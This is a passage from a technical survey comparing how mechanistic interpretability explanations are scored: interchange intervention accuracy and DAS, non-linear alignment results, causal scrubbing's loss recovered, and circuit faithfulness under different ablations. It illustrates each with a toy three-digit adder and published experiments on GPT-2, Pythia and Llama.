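Wu and colleagues tested the two-boundary explanation on 1,000 examples that Alpaca gets wrong. The best IIA was 0.71, compared with 0.88 on examples it gets right. They contrasted the 0.71 with a task accuracy of zero and suggested that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these inputs but narrowly misses the right output. The scores across layers and positions had a correlation of 0.84 with those of the main experiment, which supports their reading. But zero is too low a baseline, because IIA could be well above zero even if the swaps had no effect. Alpaca would then repeat its wrong answer, and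 since there are only two possible answers, this would count as a success whenever the swap flips the explanation's output. If that happens half the time, IIA would be 0.5.

One way to find the chance level is to make the same swaps with a random rotation instead of a learned one. This gave about 0.50 for the two boundary explanations and 0.60 for the other two, which change the answer less evenly. The last column of the table shows how far each score is along the range from this chance level to Alpaca's task accuracy of 0.85.

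| Explanation | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation | Share of the gap between chance and task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 | 114% |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 | 103% |
| Mid-point distance | 0.70 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 | 48% |

On this scale the boundary explanations are much further ahead than the raw scores suggest.

To measure how much agreement the search can create by itself, one has to run it on a network that hasn't learned anything; a random rotation doesn't show this. On a model with Alpaca's architecture and random weights, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 0.69, slightly above the 0.66 one gets by always giving the most common answer. It could even find directions that shifted this model's probability to the words "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". These alignments were accidents of the particular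 weights, and their IIA fell to zero in the new settings and on a second random model. So 0.70 for the mid-point is little better than what the search can achieve on random weights, at least without a test in new settings.

### What a score of 70% might mean

A middling IIA could mean that an explanation is right about the network on most inputs and wrong on the rest, or that it describes the network poorly on all of them. Pîslar and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model, to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. They compared explanations in which the network holds one number separately, explanations in which it adds two numbers first, and one in which it holds only the total. The last had an IIA of 100% in every layer, though it doesn't explain how the network computes the total.

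Up to layer 4, the explanations with separate numbers scored highly, and by layer 11 only the explanation with the total did. Between those layers, every explanation except the trivial one fitted partially. Among those that add two numbers first, the one starting with X + Y did best, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and doesn't yet have access to Z when it processes Y.

Their solution is to apply different explanations to different inputs. They test each explanation on every pair of inputs, swapping in both directions, and give the pair a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. For each explanation, they then group the inputs with the highest total scores, adding inputs as long as the average score within the group stays above a chosen threshold. They assign the explanation with the largest group to the inputs in that group, then repeat the procedure with the remaining inputs. Any inputs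 left at the end are assigned to the trivial explanation. The strength of the combined explanation is the share of inputs covered by non-trivial explanations, so one can plot strength against the required IIA.

For the adder, each pair that includes 7, 7, 7 scores 0.5, because the swap fails when that input is the base and succeeds when it is the source. All other pairs score 1. With a threshold of 100%, the explanation without the flag covers 999 inputs and leaves out only 7, 7, 7. This result is more useful than an IIA of 99.9% because it identifies the exception, but it takes nearly a million swaps to compute.

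Pîslar and colleagues found that combinations covered more inputs than single explanations when the threshold was high. In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluated short Boolean formulas with 64 possible inputs. They tested one explanation that holds the raw value of the first variable and another that holds its value after a possible negation. In layer 10, at an IIA of 100%, each covered at most half the inputs alone, but together they covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%, although neither of its parts reached 50% alone. In the addition task, combinations also covered more inputs in layer 7 at thresholds from 90% to 100%.

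With a threshold of 80%, every explanation of the Boolean task covered all 64 inputs, so an IIA of 80% doesn't distinguish between them. The results at 100% also need some care, because the method sorts inputs by how well the swaps worked and then scores the groups on the same swaps. This favours combinations, which have more ways to fit. The score excludes swaps between inputs in different groups. The method produces a list of inputs, so someone has to work out what the inputs in a group have in common before using the explanation to make predictions about new inputs.

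### If the alignment may be anything

DAS only considers rotations. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this, and a network might encode a variable in a way that no rotation can isolate. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment may use any invertible function instead. They proved that every network then fits every algorithm for its task, with an IIA of 100%, under five assumptions:

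- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- No two inputs lead to the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, for each possible output, there are some activations that produce it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

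The proof constructs the function so that each of its coordinates encodes the entire input, which is possible because the activations in each layer still identify the input. Any coordinate then determines any variable that the algorithm computes. After a swap, one coordinate encodes the source and the others encode the base. This mixture never occurs on ordinary runs, so the function can map it back to whatever activations make the network give the output that the algorithm predicts. This resembles ejenner's empty explanation, because here too the map performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

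The adder doesn't meet the second assumption, since the inputs 6, 8, 7 and 8, 6, 7 both give S = 14, T = 0 and c = 7. Language models typically retain more information about their inputs. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the standard architecture for language models, satisfy this assumption with probability 1 when their weights are random and rounding is ignored.

The theorem proves that a suitable function exists, but not that it can be learned from data. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a small invertible neural network. In the task of comparing two pairs, the intermediate comparisons had seemed easy to find in the early layers and hard to find in the third when using rotations. With the non-linear map, this difference disappeared and IIA was close to its maximum in all three layers. IIA exceeded 80% even when the network under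 study had random weights.

They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The explanation had one variable, for whether the giver was the first or the second person mentioned. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet the non-linear map found a perfect alignment in untrained models of every size. The largest model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training. The IIA of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

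The most telling experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to decide whether (A and B) or (B and C) holds, where A, B and C each state that two vectors are equal. A network can compute the two conjunctions first, or it can compute "A or C" first and then combine it with B. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second. With rotations, the correct algorithm had a perfect IIA in the layer where they had put it. The wrong one had an IIA of about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. With the non-linear map, the wrong algorithm had about as high an IIA as the correct one.

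Learning failed for one explanation, which simply stores the first of the four vectors in the comparison task. Its IIA stayed at about 50% with every type of map. The non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples, with an IIA above 0.99 on them, but not 1.28 million. The map's limited capacity, rather than anything about the network, therefore probably kept the score down.

### Held-out data and simpler maps

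An obvious response is to test the alignment on data that the search hasn't seen. The Pythia scores came from new sentences, but the names in them also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find an alignment for the untrained model, while the trained model still had a perfect one. Wu and colleagues' random model also failed in new settings. Held-out data that differs enough from the training data therefore seems to help rule out alignments with networks that have learned nothing. It is less clear whether it can rule out a wrong algorithm for a network that solves the task. In the experiment with the two known algorithms, the wrong one passed even though the test inputs were freshly sampled vectors.

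Another response is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues consider this reasonable if there is reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant variables linearly, but then IIA can't also serve as evidence for that belief. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade the complexity of the map against its accuracy. Researchers debated the same trade-off for probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations, and never settled it.

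How much is lost by excluding non-linear maps depends on how networks encode variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks can learn clearly non-linear encodings, but that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues cite several findings as strong evidence of non-linear encoding, including a language model that arranges the days of the week in a circle. The disagreement is partly about what "non-linear" means. A circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate, so DAS can handle this case if it swaps two coordinates together.

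A follow-up paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), shows that linear maps have a similar problem. It describes a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but affects nothing. A separate direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two into one coordinate. Swapping this coordinate between "the man" and "the woman" then changes the verb from "is" to "are", as if the subject's gender determined the verb's number.

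A little algebra shows why general linear maps do this more easily than rotations. Suppose the map is an invertible matrix A and the experimenter swaps the first coordinate. If h_b and h_s are the activations on the base and the source, the swap changes h_b by

w (r · (h_s − h_b))

where r is the first row of A and w is the first column of its inverse. The swap reads the difference between the inputs along r and writes it along w. For a rotation, r and w are the same direction. For other matrices, the only requirement is r · w = 1, so r can point almost entirely along gender and w almost entirely along verb number, with any amount of amplification. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that such a map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

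In experiments, a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates was enough to make the gender of the subject control the number of the verb in Pythia-1b, a rule that no competent model of English follows. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A plausible explanation of how it does this has a variable for whether to carry a one, but earlier work had failed to align that variable using rotations alone. With the slightly more flexible map, swaps changed the tens digit as the explanation predicts.

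Sutter, Yao and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this result shows the discovery of the carry variable. First, the same kind of map could also use the difference between sums with and without a carry to shift the answer by amounts other than 10, whereas carrying only shifts it by 10. Second, when they removed the two dimensions that the map had found, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. Nearly half of all pairs of digits add up to 10 or more, so if the model depended on these dimensions for carrying, it should have made far more mistakes. The removal test isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

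## Causal scrubbing and the percentage of loss recovered

Interchange interventions replace only activations that the alignment pairs with the explanation's variables, so they never carry the adder's flag T from one run to another. Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, replaces every activation whose replacement should do no harm if the explanation is right, including activations that the explanation leaves out. The change in the network's loss measures the misfit.

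### Replacing everything the explanation permits

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, represent the network and the explanation as graphs and pair each variable of the explanation with a node of the network. This alignment only requires knowing which inputs give a variable the same value, which anyone can find by running the explanation. It has no translation map to specify which activation stands for which value.

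In one example, an input consists of three numbers. According to the explanation, node A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, node B does the same for the second number, and node D checks whether at least one of these conditions holds. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number above 3, so A's activation on one should work equally well on the other. The explanation gives no role to the third number or to another node, C, so their values may come from any input.

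The algorithm makes as many such replacements as it can in a single run:

1. Draw a reference input at random and keep its correct answer, or label.
2. Start at the output node. For each node that feeds into it and that the explanation treats as important, draw a new input on which the paired variable has the same value as on the current input.
3. Move to that node, treat the new input as the current one, and repeat until you reach the network's inputs.
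4. For the nodes that feed into an important node but have no place in the explanation, draw one random input and copy their activations from it.
5. Compute forwards from all these activations and compare the final output with the label of the reference input.

The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many reference inputs. Every path through the network gets its own input, so one run can mix dozens of inputs, and the reference input may never enter the network. Chan and colleagues prove that this is the most random mixture possible if each node of the explanation must still receive the combinations of values it receives on ordinary runs. They replace activations with ones from real inputs, rather than with zeros or means, to remove information about the current input while keeping activations in their usual range.

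Before scrubbing, an experimenter may rewrite the network's graph in any way that leaves its output unchanged on every input. For example, one might split an activation into the value the explanation predicts and a remainder, and scrub only the remainder. Chan and colleagues rely on this freedom but regard it as one of the method's biggest theoretical problems. If a network makes no errors, for instance, one can rewrite its loss as the constant zero, which leaves nothing to explain.

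### The scale and its baseline

A scrubbed loss is hard to interpret by itself, so Chan and colleagues place it on a scale:

loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model) × 100%

L_model is the network's ordinary loss. L_shuffled is its loss with the labels randomly shuffled among the inputs, which is also the scrubbed loss of an explanation that treats nothing as important. A confident network has a higher loss on shuffled labels than a cautious guess would. Chan and colleagues chose this baseline anyway because they want to explain why the network makes its guesses.

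They warn that the percentage isn't really a fraction. It is negative if the replacements hurt performance more than shuffling the labels does, and it exceeds 100% if they improve performance. In their example of such an improvement, a model must either guess the last bit of a scrambled number, which it has no way to compute, or answer "I don't know". A correct guess earns 2 points in easy mode and 10 in hard mode, while a wrong guess loses 1 point in easy mode and 20 in hard mode. The best the model can do is guess in easy mode and abstain in hard mode, which averages 0.25 points if the modes are equally common.

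Under the false explanation that the model gives the correct answer in hard mode, scrubbing may replace a hard input with an easy one on which the model happened to guess that answer. This happens for half of the hard inputs, and the average score rises to about 2.6. Drawing every input at random gives an average score of about −1.1, so the false explanation recovers about 273% when scores are used in place of losses.

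### Refining an explanation of induction heads

In one of their two experiments, Chan and colleagues used the method on a small language model with two layers of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from some positions in a text to others. Two heads in the second layer seemed to be induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "Dursley" appeared earlier in a text that has now reached "Durs", an induction head attends to the "ley" that followed the first "Durs" and makes the model more likely to predict "ley" again.

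An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position to determine which positions it attends to, then copies values from them. In the standard account, the queries and values come directly from the words at their positions, and the keys come from a first-layer head that passes on the previous word. Scrubbing everything else from the values alone recovered 90% of the loss. The figure was 79% for the keys, 51% for the queries, and 35% for all three together.

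They then refined the explanation step by step:

| Explanation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| All first-layer heads matter, but only through their average attention to the current and previous words | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the word before those | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads work as usual, with nothing scrubbed | 91% |
| Three of those four act as if they attended only to the current word | 86% |

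Chan and colleagues deliberately accepted the drop from 91% to 86% in exchange for a more specific claim, because leaving four heads unscrubbed explains little about what they do. A further refinement raised the figure to 89% by allowing for the previous-word head's unusual behaviour around quotation marks and a few common words.

The baseline for these percentages is the loss when the two induction heads run on an unrelated text, not the loss with shuffled labels. That baseline loss was 0.213, compared with 0.160 for the intact model, so the whole scale covers a difference of 0.053, and the 35% explanation has a loss of about 0.194. Shuffled labels would presumably give a far higher loss, and on that scale even removing all of the heads' information might lower the percentage by only a few points. Percentages of loss recovered are therefore comparable only if they use the same baseline.

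### The parenthesis checker and the constant guess

The other experiment used a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. On random strings, its accuracy was 99.99% and its loss was 0.0003. Shuffling the labels raised the loss to 4.30, although 61% of the answers still matched the shuffled labels. The other 39% must therefore have had an average loss of about 11, which is high because the network is almost certain of every answer it gives.

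Chan and colleagues thought the network ran two tests on the parentheses, reading them from right to left. The count test checks that there are as many opening as closing parentheses, and the horizon test checks that the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones read so far. Two heads carry the result of the count test to the output, and a third carries the result of the horizon test.

About 26% of the strings are balanced. Assigning every string a 26% chance of being balanced gives a loss of 0.573, less than half the scrubbed loss of the final explanation. The last column of the table shows the percentages recalculated with 0.573 as the baseline.

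| Explanation | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered, shuffled baseline | Loss recovered, constant-guess baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads do the count test, one does the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 9% |
| The count test also checks that the first parenthesis is open | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| As above, with details of how the count test works | 0.53 | 88% | 8% |
| As above, with details of how the horizon test works instead | 0.68 | 84% | −19% |
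| Both sets of details | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

The authors later acknowledged that they should have reported the score of a constant guess. They still considered the final explanation meaningful, because scrubbing preserves the network's confidence, and a confident network incurs a large loss for each mistake. They expected that a simple rescaling of the scrubbed network's outputs, fitted to the data, would do much better than a constant guess. A commenter replied that they shouldn't expect anyone else to care about scores worse than a constant guess's without very extensive justification.

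The explanation does preserve some information about the answer. The scrubbed network was right on 82% of the strings, whereas always answering "unbalanced" would be right on about 74%. But a gain of about 8 percentage points over a constant answer is a much weaker result than "72% of the loss" suggests.

An explanation can also score high on this scale despite serious omissions. The explanation in the first row of the table recovered 88% of the loss, even though it omits a check that the network performs. The details of the count test depend on one first-layer head that measures the proportion of opening parentheses. When Chan and colleagues replaced that head's output on the relevant paths with its output on a random string, the loss recovered fell only from 88% to 84%.

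In another variant, they rejected a rise in the score. Their position-by-position description of the horizon test recovered 77% of the loss. When they divided the input at each position into four pieces and drew each piece from a different string, the figure rose to 84%. The description had left out some signs of imbalance in these inputs, and mixing the pieces diluted those signs. But the more specific explanation also allows all the pieces to come from the same string, and scrubbing that way still recovers 77%.

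### Errors that cancel in the adder

For the adder, let the label be the true sum a + b + c and the loss be 0 for a correct output and 1 for a wrong one. The network is wrong only on 7, 7, 7, so its loss is 0.001. Of the million ordered pairs of inputs, 55,252 have the same sum, so the shuffled loss is about 0.945.

In the explanation without the flag, S and c are important and T is not. Scrubbing therefore takes S from an input with the same S, c from an input with the same c, and T from a random input. That random input is 7, 7, 7 once in a thousand runs, and the network then outputs 0 whatever S and c are. The scrubbed loss is 0.000999, slightly below the original because 0 is the right answer for the input 0, 0, 0. The loss recovered is 100.0001%.

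But the scrubbed network makes its errors on different inputs. It nearly always answers 7, 7, 7 correctly, and it is wrong on about one in a thousand of the others. Its outputs differ from the original network's on about 0.2% of runs, but the gains and losses cancel in the average. Adding T to the explanation brings the score to exactly 100%, so the measure can't distinguish an explanation that includes the flag from one that omits it. Interchange intervention accuracy did fall, to 99.9%, when the explanation omitted the flag.

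The flag would stay hidden even if 7, 7, 7 were common. If that input made up 10% of the data, the network's loss would be 0.1. Scrubbing would also set T to 1 on 10% of runs, and the loss recovered would still be about 100%, even though the scrubbed and original outputs would differ on 18% of runs.

### Tests on graphs with known answers

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) tested the method on small hand-built graphs, where the correct explanation is known in advance. One graph added four digits in a fixed order, and the paper tested 24 explanations, one for each possible order. The scrubbed loss ranked these explanations sensibly. The correct explanation had a squared error of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels, and the error grew with the number of wrong intermediate steps in the explanation. Swapping the two digits of the first addition left the error unchanged, as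 it should.

The percentage of loss recovered can be 100% for a false explanation if the graph being explained makes errors of its own. In one example, the input was a list of digits followed by a last element of either 1 or −1, and the label was the sum of the whole list. The graph's output was always 2 too high, so its average absolute error was 2. The false explanation was that the last element doesn't matter. Scrubbing under this explanation replaced a 1 with a −1 in a quarter of runs, which reduced the error to 0, and a −1 with a 1 in another quarter, which raised it to 4. The average error therefore stayed at 2. With shuffled labels it was 6, so the false explanation recovered 100% of the loss.

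In a simpler case, the labels were the exclusive-or of two bits (1 if they differ, 0 if they are equal), and the graph returned the first bit. The incorrect explanation that the graph returns the second bit had the same loss as the graph, about 0.5. The post counts this as 100% recovered too, but shuffled labels also give 0.5, so the formula divides zero by zero.

Both cases involve a graph that performs imperfectly. When a network makes errors, improvement on some inputs can offset decline on others, so the post advises caution with networks that do badly on the task. It also warns about vague explanations. If a single node stands for "sorts the list", scrubbing can't show whether the network uses quicksort or mergesort. An explanation with a separate node for each step of quicksort would fail on a network that uses mergesort.

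In the comments, Buck Shlegeris, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, regretted presenting it as a test of explanations. He preferred to describe it as a way to compute one strong prediction that follows from an explanation. A false explanation can yield a true prediction, so passing proves little. Failing is more informative, although he was unsure how much a middling score should count against an explanation.

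### Whether noise needs explaining

An obvious repair is to compare the scrubbed output with the original output on each input. Chan and colleagues considered a similar change, comparing whole distributions instead of averages, but decided against it because an explanation would then have to account for any noise that drives part of the network's behaviour. Researchers would even have to explain the outputs of a network with random weights, which does nothing interesting.

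Chan and colleagues had in mind the noise that arises because networks sometimes store two features in one neuron, which makes the features interfere. In their model, the output contains a term proportional to x₁x₂ that serves no purpose. Scrubbing replaces this term with its value on a random input, so the errors land on the wrong inputs but have the right average size. Chan and colleagues see this as a success, since the network does tolerate random errors. However, the result depends on how one writes the graph. Splitting the term into two equal halves and drawing them from different inputs halves its variance. The interference then looks less harmful than it is, and an explanation can leave out something useful without lowering its score.

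A commenter on the *Causal scrubbing* appendix objected that a completely different function can have the same loss. Suppose a network computes sin(x), but the correct answer is 0 everywhere in the evaluation data. If scrubbing turns the network into cos(x), the squared error stays the same and the explanation recovers 100% of the loss. One of the authors replied that somebody who wants to know why the network computes sin(x) should measure the distance from sin(x) instead, but added that comparing outputs doesn't solve the whole problem either. If a network computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), an explanation with only the first term reproduces every output but misses the other two terms.

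Commenters on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* had a similar dispute. One defended the average loss, arguing that understanding random interference wouldn't help predict whether a mechanism will work on new data. Another replied that a rule with no net effect on one set of inputs may be decisive on another, and so may an exception memorised during training. The adder's flag is such an exception. It responds to one particular input, but its effect on the average loss is indistinguishable from that of noise.

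The post recommends looking at the loss on individual samples, and reports that Redwood's researchers had started doing so too. In the adder, averaging over many scrubbed runs for each input makes the flag easy to see. The loss on 7, 7, 7 falls from 1 to 0.001, while on nearly every other input it rises from 0 to 0.001. If a single number is needed, one can average the absolute change in loss, as a commenter suggested. This average is about 0.002 for the adder and 1 for the list with the wrong offset, while the difference in average loss is essentially zero for both. However, it also counts harmless interference as misfit.

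Chan and colleagues proposed a different safeguard, in which an adversary may add details to an explanation. If adding a true detail changes the scrubbed loss considerably, the original explanation was incomplete. This safeguard shows that the 84% for the horizon test is inflated, because the adversary can require that the four pieces come from the same string. Chan and colleagues hadn't solved the case in which the adversary rewrites the network's graph in a way incompatible with the original explanation.

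For the adder, an adversary gains nothing by adding T, because the loss is 0.001 with or without it. A stricter variant from the comments always makes the worst replacement that the explanation permits. It takes T from 7, 7, 7 on every run, which raises the loss to 0.999 and lowers the loss recovered to about −6%. Like the worst-case distances of Beckers and colleagues, this variant detects the flag but does not measure how often it matters.

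### Use since 2025

Causal scrubbing remains a standard reference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to check that a circuit causes a behaviour. Geiger and colleagues restate causal scrubbing in terms of causal abstraction. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) credits it with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation.

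Researchers also use the name "causal scrubbing" for looser tests. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) studied networks that reconstruct speech from electrodes in the brain. These networks work better on speech spoken aloud than on imagined speech. The researchers copied a small block of activations from a run on spoken words into a run on imagined words, and filled the rest of the layer with activations from another, randomly chosen spoken example. The reconstruction's correlation with the true sound was 0.67, compared with 0.56 for a random block of the same size. In the opposite direction, the chosen block and the random one both scored 0.575. The researchers did not explain what the block computes, so the test concerns only where the information is. However, the random block of the same size is an easier baseline to interpret than shuffled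 labels.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models at OpenAI with most weights fixed at zero, so that their circuits would be small enough to read. One circuit, which selects the single or double quotation mark that closes a string, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The researchers checked their circuits with mean ablation. They acknowledge that the circuits don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing and that even one of its conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, so they leave full scrubbing as a goal for future work.

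## Circuit and reconstruction scores under ablation

Most tests of a circuit are simpler than causal scrubbing. The experimenter runs the network on an input, leaves the circuit's components alone, ablates everything else, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. Researchers call the usual score faithfulness. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it as

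faithfulness = ( m(circuit) − m(nothing) ) / ( m(network) − m(nothing) )

Here m is a measure of performance averaged over a set of inputs. m(circuit) is its value when the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit, and m(nothing) is its value when the experimenter ablates everything. For language models, m is often the logit difference, which is the right word's logit minus that of a wrong alternative. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next word before converting the scores into probabilities.

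A circuit can have a high faithfulness score even though the rest of the network could perform the same task without it. To check for this, researchers also compute completeness, which uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps the rest. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

In the adder, the circuit consists of S and c and leaves out the flag, T. Setting T to zero on every run raises the network's accuracy from 99.9% to 100%. With S, T and c all set to zero, the output is always 0, which is right for one input in a thousand. Faithfulness is therefore (1 − 0.001) / (0.999 − 0.001), or about 100.1%. Completeness is 0, because without S and c the network still outputs 0 every time. The circuit looks perfect on both scores even though it omits the flag. If m measures agreement with the network's own output instead of accuracy, faithfulness is 99.9%.

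### What each ablation removes

The score depends on what replaces the missing activations. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information about the current input that later steps need, and only this damage shows how much the component matters. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later steps treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of values that never occurs.

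To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson use optimal ablation, which replaces an activation with the constant that does the least damage on average. They find this constant by gradient descent. No other replacement that is independent of the current input can do less damage. Resampling, for example, amounts to choosing a constant at random on each run, so its average damage can't be lower than that of the best constant.

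The adder's variable S, which has an average of 9, illustrates the difference. The table gives the mean squared change in the output for each kind of ablation, ignoring the flag.

| Value put in place of S | Mean squared change in output | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 97.5 | Does the network need S at all, including what is true of S on every input? |
| Its mean, 9 | 16.5 | Does the network need to know how S differs from its average? |
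| S from a random input | 33 | How much harm does a realistic but wrong S do? |
| The best constant, also 9 | 16.5 | How well can the network do with no information about the current S? |

By Li and Janson's reasoning, the effect of deletion is 16.5, so spoofing accounts for about five sixths of the effect of zero ablation. The mean is the best constant here only because the output depends linearly on S and the measure is squared error. The mean of T, for example, is 0.001, a value that T never takes and that the network's rule doesn't cover.

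Like Sutter and colleagues, Li and Janson used indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to name the person who receives something. They compared the methods on GPT-2 small. For the median component, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 17.7% of that of resampling and 33.0% of that of mean ablation.

It was much closer (88.9%) to the effect of counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a matching sentence with different names. Counterfactual ablation tests only what differs between the two sentences. It also requires a suitable partner for every sentence, which may be impossible to devise for more general behaviours.

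The loss of whole circuits also depends on the ablation method. With 1,000 connections, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 88% lower than the best one under resampling and 62% lower than the best one under mean ablation. Li and Janson conclude that small circuits explain more of the behaviour than people had thought. But the constants may account for some of the lower loss. A constant is the same for every sentence, so it can carry only what all the sentences have in common, such as the fact that the next word is a name. The circuit then doesn't have to explain that part.

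Experimenters also choose whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what one particular component receives. In the adder, the digit c feeds both the flag and the output. Ablating the node c by setting it to zero makes nearly every answer wrong. Setting c to zero only on the edge to the flag keeps T at 0 and makes every answer right. Ablating the node therefore tests whether anything uses c, while ablating that edge tests only whether the flag does.

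A circuit's measured accuracy can depend greatly on which edges the test keeps. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that had to copy a sequence of words. Their source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component from which the circuit uses at least one edge. It gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher than a test that kept only the circuit's own edges. A claim about edges needs the stricter test, since much of the accuracy under source-level evaluation may come from edges outside the circuit.

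### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices that an experimenter makes when ablating a circuit, and found that seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations. They then varied these choices for a published circuit for indirect object identification. Its discoverers had reported a faithfulness of 87%, using mean ablation of nodes at particular positions in the sentence.

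Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% when the ablation was specific to the circuit's positions. This median particularly concerned Miller and colleagues because edge ablation at specific positions most closely matches what the circuit's discoverers claimed. Ablating at every position gave lower scores. Resampling also gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was not statistically significant for edges. The number of sentences used to compute the mean and the order of the names in the sentence also affected the scores.

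The score also depends on whether one averages the logit differences before dividing, or divides for each sentence and then averages the ratios. Suppose that on two sentences the network has logit differences of 4 and 0.1, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Dividing the averages gives 85%, but averaging the ratios gives about 290%, because dividing by 0.1 gives the second sentence a ratio of 500%. For the real circuit, some sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the network on average but not on many single sentences, and they recommended reporting the worst case as well as the average.

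Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly defines the task, so no single method gives the true score. They studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the position of each character. Position doesn't vary between inputs, so resampling leaves this information intact and the correct circuit can omit the edge. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the correct circuit must include the edge. Earlier researchers had searched with resampling but checked the results against the circuit that is correct for zero ablation, and their three algorithms appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both steps and had all three algorithms work on edges, each recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

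### Scores of 0.20 and 3.48

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied sentences that are ambiguous at first. "The guitarist knew the song" may end there or continue with "was". "After the politician signed the bill" may continue with a comma, or with "was" if the bill is the subject of the next clause. Hanna and Mueller looked for circuits in Pythia-70m, a small language model, that determine which continuation gets the higher probability.

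Hanna and Mueller's circuits consist of features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The "guitarist" circuit had 155 features and a faithfulness of 0.20. The "politician" circuit had 65 features and a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning that ablating everything else more than tripled the preference it was supposed to explain. In both cases, they left all features in the model's earliest layers intact, which helped the circuits.

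They think the circuit scored 3.48 because it lacks many features that favour the comma. Some features push towards one continuation and others push against it, and the score measures only the net effect. Suppose the features' effects simply add, with 10 units pushing towards "was" and 6 against, for a net preference of 4. A circuit with all of the 10 and none of the 6 scores 2.5. A circuit with 4 of the 10 and none of the 6 scores exactly 1, even though it misses three quarters of the activity. A score of 3.48 at least makes the omission obvious, which a score near 1 would not.

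When Hanna and Mueller lowered the threshold for including a feature, faithfulness moved slowly and unevenly towards 1, and circuits needed many hundreds of features to get close. For a larger model, Gemma-2-2b, circuits of about 180 features scored only 0.07 and 0.23, and scores close to 1 required more than a thousand features. That is too many to interpret by hand, so they analysed the incomplete circuits.

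A circuit with a bad faithfulness score can still contain features that matter. Turning the interpretable features in those circuits up or down reversed Pythia's preference, including on a larger set with nearly 8,000 sentences of each type, while doing the same to random features changed little.

### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores can be used to choose between circuits, even if they are arbitrary in absolute terms. They started with circuits that other researchers had found in language models for four tasks, and with ten small transformers whose mechanisms were known. To build alternatives of the same size, they removed some of a circuit's components at random and added equally many from outside it, swapping anywhere from one component to 75% of the circuit.

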